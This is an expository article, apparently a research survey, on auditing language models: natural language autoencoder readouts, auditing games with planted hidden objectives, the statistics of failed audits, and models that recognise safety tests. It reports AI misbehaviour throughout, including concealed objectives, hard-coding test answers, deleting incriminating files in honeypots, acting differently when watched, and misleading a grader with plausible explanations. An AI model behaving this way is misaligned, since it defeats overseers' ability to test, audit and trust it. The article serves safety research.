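The 60.2 per cent may slightly understate the method's performance. Denamganaï assumed that the original readouts were true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of claims from the released pair for the same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted. Some rival readouts probably replaced one false detail with another, so in those cases no judge could have preferred the original for being true.

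His results count against one worry, that the pair might develop a private code in which words no longer mean what they seem to. Having an outside model reword the readouts usually made little difference to the reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they paraphrased readouts or translated them into French. The errors in the readouts are mostly false statements in ordinary English.

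### The rabbit readout, line by line

The best-known readout comes from a poem. The prompt was "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break, and Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the full readout for the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. It has five paragraphs, and these are its main claims:

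| Claim in the readout | Result | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The text is light, comic verse | Roughly right | Compare with the prompt |
| It contains "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick" | Wrong wording, and nobody eats the carrot | Compare with the prompt |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | False | Compare with the prompt |
| Somebody asks for help fixing a poem | False | Compare with the prompt |
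| It has a line about wearing a white jacket | False | Compare with the prompt |
| The carrot line is the second of two | False, it is the first | Compare with the prompt |
| The word before the line break is "rabbit" | False, it is "it" | Compare with the prompt |
| The verse will turn out to be about a rabbit | Supported | The model's next line, and steering |
| It might end with an actor in a rabbit suit | Unchecked | None published |

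Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the white jacket as an example of an invented detail. But the rabbit appears in all five paragraphs, so the advice about recurring themes works well here.

To test the rabbit claim, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the readout. They passed the original and edited readouts through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team reported that this worked about half the time and that some of the output was odd.

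This is evidence that something at the line break affects the rhyme, but the team acknowledges that the added direction might just make "mouse" more likely anywhere. The evidence is also weakened by a second result: Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme when the team replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. The same replacement did work consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The test can't be used to check the white jacket or the other inventions, because they were in both versions and would largely cancel out in the subtraction.

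A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The team edited the readout so that it described even numbers as penalised. Steering with the difference between the two versions produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction, and the team concluded that the readout captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have responded as it would to a prompt containing the edited words. They think the state is causally connected to the choice but could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment doesn't show which. The team also reports that the behaviour was brittle and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

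### What a reader of the prompt would have guessed

The verbaliser isn't given the prompt, so if it correctly names an unusual detail, the activation almost certainly carried that detail. But the verbaliser is a complete language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. For example, if it picks up a carrot and a line ending in "grab it" from the activation, it can infer "rabbit" even if the activation doesn't contain that word.

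The obvious control is to give another language model only the prompt and ask what the first model is thinking. If its answer matches the readout, the readout adds little to what the prompt already suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model with the full input would probably do well on all their accuracy tests, so they use those tests only to compare verbalisers with each other. Denamganaï says he has not run the control on his comparisons either.

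The warm start offers a partial substitute, because Claude wrote the descriptions used in it from text alone. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the FVE was 0.61 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 0.70. At Anthropic, the warm start accounted for roughly half of the final FVE. A sensible description of the text therefore seems to be enough for a large part of good reconstruction.

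Other researchers have begun to test the question more directly. Lek and colleagues cite work by Millicent Li and colleagues showing that such readouts can reflect the verbaliser's own stored knowledge, and a benchmark by Adam Karvonen and colleagues that tests whether readouts improve predictions of behaviour beyond what the prompt allows. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests a different method by keeping the candidate concepts fixed, swapping in another activation and checking whether the concepts' ranking changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. When they gave the verbaliser the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, it recovered the word for most of the models. This is good evidence that the verbaliser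 uses the activations, as long as the prompts and answers don't give the word away.

In Anthropic's most convincing example, the readouts revealed something that a reader of the prompt would probably have missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the readouts mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the readouts named the coming language well before the switch and rarely named any other foreign language. The team guessed that somebody had translated prompts into English and left the answers untranslated, and then found training data of this kind.

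### Using a readout as evidence

A readout alone can justify moderate confidence about the broad subject of an activation, especially if the subject recurs. It can also suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of, as in the Russian case. A specific claim about the prompt has to be checked against the prompt, which is easy. A claim about the model's reasoning needs both a control that is given only the text, to show that the claim isn't just a good guess, and an experiment that would come out differently if the claim were false.

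Researchers also need to check the same claim they publish. In another case, the team asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The readouts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and they also referred to deception at the point where it gave the answer. A second method, which traces the influence of SAE features on the output, supported the suggestion that the model had relied on its own answer. The team took the references to deception to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. That may be right, but the second method didn't test it, because it showed only which answer had more influence.

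Šekrst and Geld object that readouts are hardest to confirm by other means in the cases where confirmation matters most. Researchers can check a readout about a rhyme by steering, but they have no independent record of a hidden aim or of an unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test. The Russian case shows that this objection is slightly too pessimistic, since training data can sometimes confirm a claim about why a model behaves as it does. But that confirmation required access to Anthropic's training data. Outsiders can run the released pairs on open models, but for Claude they have only the readouts and checks that Anthropic has published.

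## Testing interpretability methods on models with planted objectives

Researchers have no independent record of a model's hidden aims unless they plant an aim themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular objective or habit and not to admit it. Investigators who don't know what the team planted then try to find it, and the team compares their answers with what it trained. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory flies and mice.

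The first team knows the training data and can test how the model behaves, but doesn't know how the network stores the trait. A game can therefore show that a method led someone to the right answer, but not that the method described the mechanism correctly.

### A model that pleases its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known auditing game. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

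Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the design for their natural language autoencoders, describe its two training stages. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included harmless biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and harmful ones, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. Marks and colleagues held back the other five as a test. The model also acted on biases that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

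Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the planted objective, using SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send prompts and didn't find it. Since that team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which of them mattered.

Later work that used AI agents instead of human teams suggests that success depended on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13 per cent of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that these agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model,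 but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The SAE may have served mainly to search the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on general text only. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the training data, while the SAE didn't reliably help in any set-up. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found readouts that described this as a known reward-model bias.

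This is the best evidence so far that the readouts can reveal a hidden objective, but the auditors had an advantage they wouldn't have in a natural case. They read activations from just before the model's midpoint because earlier researchers had located a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to prefer that layer. Readouts from autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, the usual choice, included individual biases but never the idea that connects them. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

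### AuditBench

A single model with one objective provides little basis for comparing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations about AI safety or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated it and half on documents that described it. Each version had two variants that differed in how strongly they resisted questioning.

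The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it had to give ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that at least one guess matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

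| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
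| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker resistance. On those targets, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the more resistant models, they lowered it by three to four points. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

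An average over 14 behaviours can hide a tool's large effect on one of them. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's scepticism about AI regulation in one run out of 16, and adding an SAE raised this to eight. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The agent succeeded more often with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations (14 runs), and with two of the prompting tools (15 runs each).

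### When the right evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools by checking whether their output contained information about the planted behaviour. Many tools that passed this check didn't make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The simplest explanation is that the agent didn't use the tools it had. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. This explains why the same technique did much better when a helper model generated the prompts automatically.

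A tool can also divert the agent from a search that would have worked. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering was worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

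The remaining problem is turning a clue into a hypothesis. One planted habit was to write code that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. Anyone who knew about the habit would see that these features were close to the answer, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. So if the person judging relevance knows what was planted, showing that a tool surfaces the right concept is weaker evidence than it seems.

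Some of the gap must be due to the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The figures measure how well the tools work when Haiku 4.5 uses them, and a stronger model might make better use of the same features.

### From planted traits to natural ones

A developer wants to know whether a method would find an objective that nobody planted. Durán and Formanek's reliabilism supports inferring this from the method's success on planted objectives only if the two situations are similar, and they are known to differ in several ways.

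A planted trait usually comes from training on many texts about one subject, which can change how the model processes even unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with planted traits. They ran each model and its original on random web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the result over the first few tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences translated into words such as "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at naming the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

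A question can happen to uncover a trait because of how the trait was planted. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), asking models whether they had any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to discover implanted false facts, because the training documents repeatedly described those facts as surprising. Training data would probably not contain such a clue to a fault that arose by accident.

Planting a trait can also make it harder to find than a natural one. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 models from an earlier collection. A standard tool that translates activations into likely words worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities, and its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Training that damages a model may therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is, though 19 models are too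 few to say by how much.

A model may sometimes barely show its planted behaviour, in which case a tool's failure to find it is little evidence about the tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model without the added training. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their main models showed the planted behaviour more than the original did, but this is an easier test to pass.

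One way to address these problems is to plant the same trait in many ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often, so that the quirk's strength couldn't explain why it was easier to detect in some versions. Large differences in detection remained. Activation oracles identified the quirk about 41 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time in versions where the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's ordinary training data. Those versions probably most resemble faults that arise naturally.

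Minder and colleagues had found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the telltale traces. This remedy looked less reliable when Szablewski and colleagues tried it with equal amounts of both. The oracles' accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. No training method was consistently the hardest across quirks and tools, although the integrated versions were usually among the hardest. The models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a commercial model. Even there, though, a result from one way of planting a trait can't be assumed to hold for another.

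The other reply is to use faults that arose in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from models answering real users' prompts. In one, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that generates random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the familiar names had evidently caused the misreading.

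Prompt-editing experiments supply a different kind of ground truth, because the researchers know what an edit does even if they don't know the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then let it consult activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these improved its predictions for either of the two models studied.

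They suggest that planted traits can be detected because they are out of place. If a model has learned to conceal a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. When the behaviour was not planted, its cause was usually already in the prompt, and the tools showed both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The autoencoder's readouts included a causal claim for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked.

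This isn't a direct test of whether the tools can find a hidden objective, because the predictor could see the prompt and the researchers had selected behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt could explain. The tools may do better on an objective that operates across many prompts, which is more like the planted cases. But success in auditing games can no longer be taken as a sign that the tools explain behaviour in general.

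Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the natural cases in which the autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the case where Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. A Claude Opus model could guess the cause in every case from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the Russian example considerably. The readouts did lead Anthropic to the faulty training data, but a person who had asked another model for ideas might have found it too. Three of the four researchers behind the new study had also worked on the autoencoder, so the study is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method.

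Testing on natural faults also has a selection problem, because researchers can only use faults that somebody has already noticed, and these are likely to be the ones that show in ordinary behaviour. Planted objectives remain the only way to practise on faults that behaviour doesn't readily reveal.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an audit finds nothing. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden objective, and let d be the detection rate, the chance that the search finds such an objective if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has one after all:

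P(objective | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, π is 10 per cent. A search with a detection rate of 90 per cent misses 10 of them and finds nothing in the 900 clean models, so 10 of the 910 models that pass, or about 1 per cent, have a hidden objective. A search with a detection rate of 30 per cent misses 70, so 70 of the 970 models that pass, or about 7 per cent, have one. That is only slightly below the original 10 per cent, but an audit report could describe both searches in the same words.

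The probability would fall only from 10 to 8.8 per cent at the 13 per cent rate that Bricken and colleagues measured for a single run, and to 6.1 per cent at the 42 per cent rate for their pooled runs. Both rates come from one model with a planted objective, so they are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for describing a real audit.

Repeating a search adds little evidence if the method tends to miss the same objectives each time. Suppose a method has an average detection rate of 50 per cent, and the probability that a model has a hidden objective is 10 per cent before testing. If every run had an independent even chance of success, ten runs would all miss an objective about once in 1,000 times, and finding nothing in ten runs would lower the probability to about 0.01 per cent. But if the method always finds half of all objectives and never finds the rest, ten runs give no more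 evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 5.3 per cent. The AuditBench results are somewhere between these two cases, since chat alone found some behaviours in nearly every run and others hardly ever. Reports of an average detection rate should therefore include the rate for each behaviour.

The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. If a search wrongly reports an objective in a fraction f of clean models, the term (1 − π) in the formula becomes (1 − π)(1 − f). When f equals d, the search flags clean and faulty models equally often, and finding nothing leaves the probability of a fault at 10 per cent. AuditBench can't be used to estimate f, because all of its models have a planted behaviour and the agent must always make ten guesses. It measures whether an investigator who knows that a model has a planted behaviour can identify it, whereas a developer first needs to find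 out whether there is anything to identify.

Answering that question requires testing both clean and faulty models, with investigators who don't know which is which. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test of this kind. GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models, some with planted flaws and some without, through an interface that looked the same for both. These models are much simpler than a chatbot, but the test's design doesn't depend on their simplicity.

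A search that raises few false alarms can still miss most of what it is meant to find. *CleanScore* (2026) reports simulations of an audit that checks for an unfair advantage on the published version of a benchmark's questions. When there was no advantage, the audit wrongly reported one at most 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers planted an advantage of ten percentage points, the audit detected it in 5 per cent of simulations on one benchmark and 11 per cent on another. At the 5 per cent detection rate, a clean result would lower the estimated probability of such an advantage only from 10 per cent to about 9.6 per cent.

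Nobody knows how often audits detect naturally occurring hidden objectives, and detection rates for planted ones vary widely. In AuditBench, they range from an average of 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models to 86.6 per cent for the best tool on the easiest group. Even if these were true detection rates and there were no false alarms, a search that found nothing would lower a 10 per cent prior probability of a hidden objective to between 1.5 and 8 per cent, depending on which group the audited model resembles.

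## Safety tests that the model recognises as tests

A search for a hidden objective may find nothing because the model behaves well whenever it seems to be under examination. Ordinary safety tests have the same weakness. An evaluator gives a model 100 opportunities to misbehave, sees it take none, and predicts that it will behave well once the public uses it. That prediction assumes the model would have acted the same way if it had taken the situation as real.

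Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and r₀ its rate in tests it takes to be real. The evaluator measures

measured rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

If a model recognises 90 per cent of safety tests as tests and never behaves unsafely in them, but behaves unsafely in 10 per cent of the tests it does not recognise, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour is 1 per cent. If the model takes nearly all real requests to be real, its rate in use will be close to 10 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

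Models can behave differently when a prompt mentions monitoring. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Some prompts hinted that the answers might be monitored, and others hinted that they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, the difference in how often a model followed the rule under the two kinds of prompt ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models.

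A model usually isn't told that it is taking a safety test, so it has to recognise the test from clues. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different. Researchers can easily count how often a model mentions being tested, but to predict its behaviour outside tests, they need to know whether recognising a test changes what it does.

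### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to measure that change. The model wrote that it suspected a test, or refused on those grounds, in about 13 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor. The rate was 16.6 per cent in scenarios run by the UK AI Security Institute and 58 per cent in those run by Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator. These figures come from different scenarios, so they don't contradict each other.

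The institute's figures for two earlier models were 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. But when the institute directly asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. Sonnet 4.5 may be more likely than they were to mention tests, but not much better at recognising them.

Anthropic then tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. Its researchers collected 14 directions in activation space that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The researchers steered the model away from these directions in several tests, including 100 "honeypots", scenarios in which the model could misbehave, seemingly without being caught. In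 one, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nothing would be logged.

| Test | Stated suspicion | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

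In the honeypot tests, steering the model away from any of the directions reduced its stated suspicion, but for most directions the misbehaviour rate stayed at 5 per cent or less. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It added that this needn't involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

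An earlier snapshot from the same training run reacted more strongly to steering, and some of its rates under steering exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to its awareness of being tested. This is plausible but assumes that steering suppressed that awareness equally well in both snapshots.

### Whether steering is a clean correction

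The 8 or 9 per cent rate of misbehaviour produced by the most effective direction would be the model's true rate only if steering removed all recognition of tests and changed nothing else.

Strong steering might change a model's behaviour simply by damaging the model. To check this, Anthropic steered along ten random SAE features of the same length as the awareness features. The random features reduced stated suspicion less and produced no misbehaviour, so general damage is unlikely to explain the awareness features' effects. The control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic didn't standardise their lengths and a longer vector disturbs the model more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports such disruption in one open model, Qwen3-32B, which sometimes returned nothing under steering.

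Comparing an awareness direction with random directions can't show whether it also represents something the model needs in real use. An obvious candidate is fake or suspicious content, because a model less sensitive to it may be easier for a real fraudster to use. Anthropic's paired prompts didn't refer to good or bad behaviour, which makes it less likely that the direction simply mixes awareness with ethics, but Anthropic says it can't rule this out.

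Anthropic met the same difficulty with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. The card adds that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real use. If so, the steering removes a protection that the model would keep after release, and the rate measured with steering overestimates how often the released model would cooperate.

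The steered rate could also be too low, because some recognition of the test may survive steering. According to thezvi, steering had little effect on unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6, at least under some conditions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that steering reduced it on the three alignment tests where there was an appreciable amount.

As a better control, researchers could steer along directions of the same length that represent fraud or harmfulness, and check whether these raise misbehaviour as much as the directions that represent awareness of being tested. They could also remove whatever an awareness direction shares with those concepts and see whether the effect remains. The most direct check would apply the steering to requests from real people attempting misuse. If this made the model more compliant, the steering would be removing more than the model's recognition of tests.

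Tim Hua and colleagues provided a positive control by training a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. Steering the model towards treating its situation as deployment made it add the annotation less often. So steering can weaken behaviour that is known to depend on recognising a test, at least when researchers trained that dependence into the model. For Sonnet 4.5, the steering result is good evidence that recognition matters on some tests, but a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves after release.

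### Zero failures in 100 tests

A simple calculation shows how much evidence recognition can destroy. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each of n independent tests, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 100 of its safety tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 per cent. Now suppose the model recognised 90 of the tests and would have passed those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 10 are informative, and 10 passes out of 10 give a bound of about 26 per cent. An evaluator who didn't know the model had recognised any tests would still report 100 passes out of 100.

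In the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, the model voiced suspicion on over 80 of the 100 prompts. On the same assumption, fewer than 20 of the tests were informative, so the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate is at least 14 per cent. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 per cent, so the unsteered result doesn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 is no better than Sonnet 4 in situations it takes to be real. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion every time, so there are no informative tests from which to calculate a bound.

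Treating recognised tests as worthless is the most pessimistic assumption. If recognising a test did not change the model's behaviour, all 100 tests would count and the bound would be 3 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 on about 26,000 prompts from its blackmail and sabotage suite with extended reasoning switched on, and saw no deceptive actions. If those assumptions held, the upper bound on the rate of deceptive actions would be about 0.01 per cent. But in the system card for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic describes the suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Haiku 4.5 recognised them as tests so often that Anthropic chose not to report full results. Because the variants are so similar and recognisable, thousands of them may provide little more evidence than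 three tests.

### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

To correct the bound, an evaluator has to know which tests the model recognised. The usual method is to count written statements of suspicion, but this can mislead badly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent with Opus 4.6.

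If each model recognised tests as often while working as it did when asked, the share of silent runs in which it had recognised the test rose from under 2 per cent to about 44 per cent ((45.5 − 2.3)/97.7 ≈ 0.44). The true figure may be lower because being asked can prompt suspicion. But anyone who looked only at the unprompted statements would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Researchers have also looked in models' activations for signs that they recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, whose readouts are often wrong in detail, and found such signs in Opus 4.6 on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. The figure was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai.

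Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained such figures by sampling 50 tokens from each response and counting the response if any of the 50 readouts referred to an evaluation. This method is sensitive to false alarms. If one readout in 200 wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 22 per cent of responses (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) from false alarms alone. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are much rarer than one in 200, at least in ordinary chat.

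Real coding sessions are a closer comparison for coding tests. The method flagged 2 of 50 such sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent, so the 26 per cent result is more clearly above the real-session rate than the 16 per cent result.

The method can also miss recognition. On a blackmail test, it detected recognition less often than the model expressed it in writing, and there was no mention of the suspicion in readouts from tokens right beside a written one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare conditions, and the 26 per cent can't be used as the value of *a* in the formula.

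Donnelly and colleagues built a case where they could check each answer. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the share of replies with the symbol from 5 to 94 per cent. The team then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using ten probes, 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles, but none predicted it reliably.

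The study didn't test natural language autoencoders, and all its tools were built on the original model, so the added training may have changed the signals that the tools relied on. Still, the clues in the prompts were conspicuous. Because the tools failed in this easy case, it is risky to treat finding no sign of suspicion in a model's activations as proof that the model suspected nothing.

Probes for test recognition often look more accurate than they are because researchers score them on telling benchmark prompts from ordinary chats. Heidari and colleagues' probes made that distinction moderately well on six open models. But across individual prompts, the probes' readings barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested, and in four of the six models random directions correlated at least as well. Steering along the probe's direction still made some models mention tests more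 often, so a direction can affect what a model writes about tests without revealing when the model has recognised one.

### What written reasoning can show

When a model writes that it suspects a test, that is fairly good evidence that it recognised that particular test, but it doesn't show that recognition changed the outcome. Apollo Research noticed that Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more honest in runs where its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested, but an obviously artificial prompt could cause both the awareness and the honesty.

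Editing a model's reasoning is a stronger test of whether thoughts about evaluation affect its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues summarise two studies that did this. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open models' answers. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the test, so one result can't be used to correct every score.

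A model's stated reasoning also doesn't always show what influenced its decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) studied whether four leading models check for risks before they act. The severity of possible harm and the cost of checking influenced their decisions most, but the models' stated reasons didn't reliably reveal which factors mattered.

Anthropic said in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that it had no workable test of whether reasoning is faithful, because its earlier tests relied on misbehaviour that newer models rarely show. It still expected the reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful, partly because it had reviewed many training transcripts without finding clearly misleading cases. Reviewing transcripts can reveal reasoning that visibly conflicts with later actions, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that this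 method misses anything that never appears in the text.

A model's account of its work can also mislead reviewers. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes checking runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 explained its solutions so plausibly that the grader seemed to be wrong, until a closer look showed that the numbers in its explanations did not match those in its code.

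### Which way the error runs

Stated awareness can grow during training even when nobody intends it to. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run focused on capabilities. Heidari and colleagues found signs of it in 0.9 per cent of answers from the open model Olmo3-32B before fine-tuning and 6.1 per cent of answers from the final reasoning version. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

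Recent system cards address this problem but differ in what they measure. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Its card for Claude Mythos 5, published the same month, described the model's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized".

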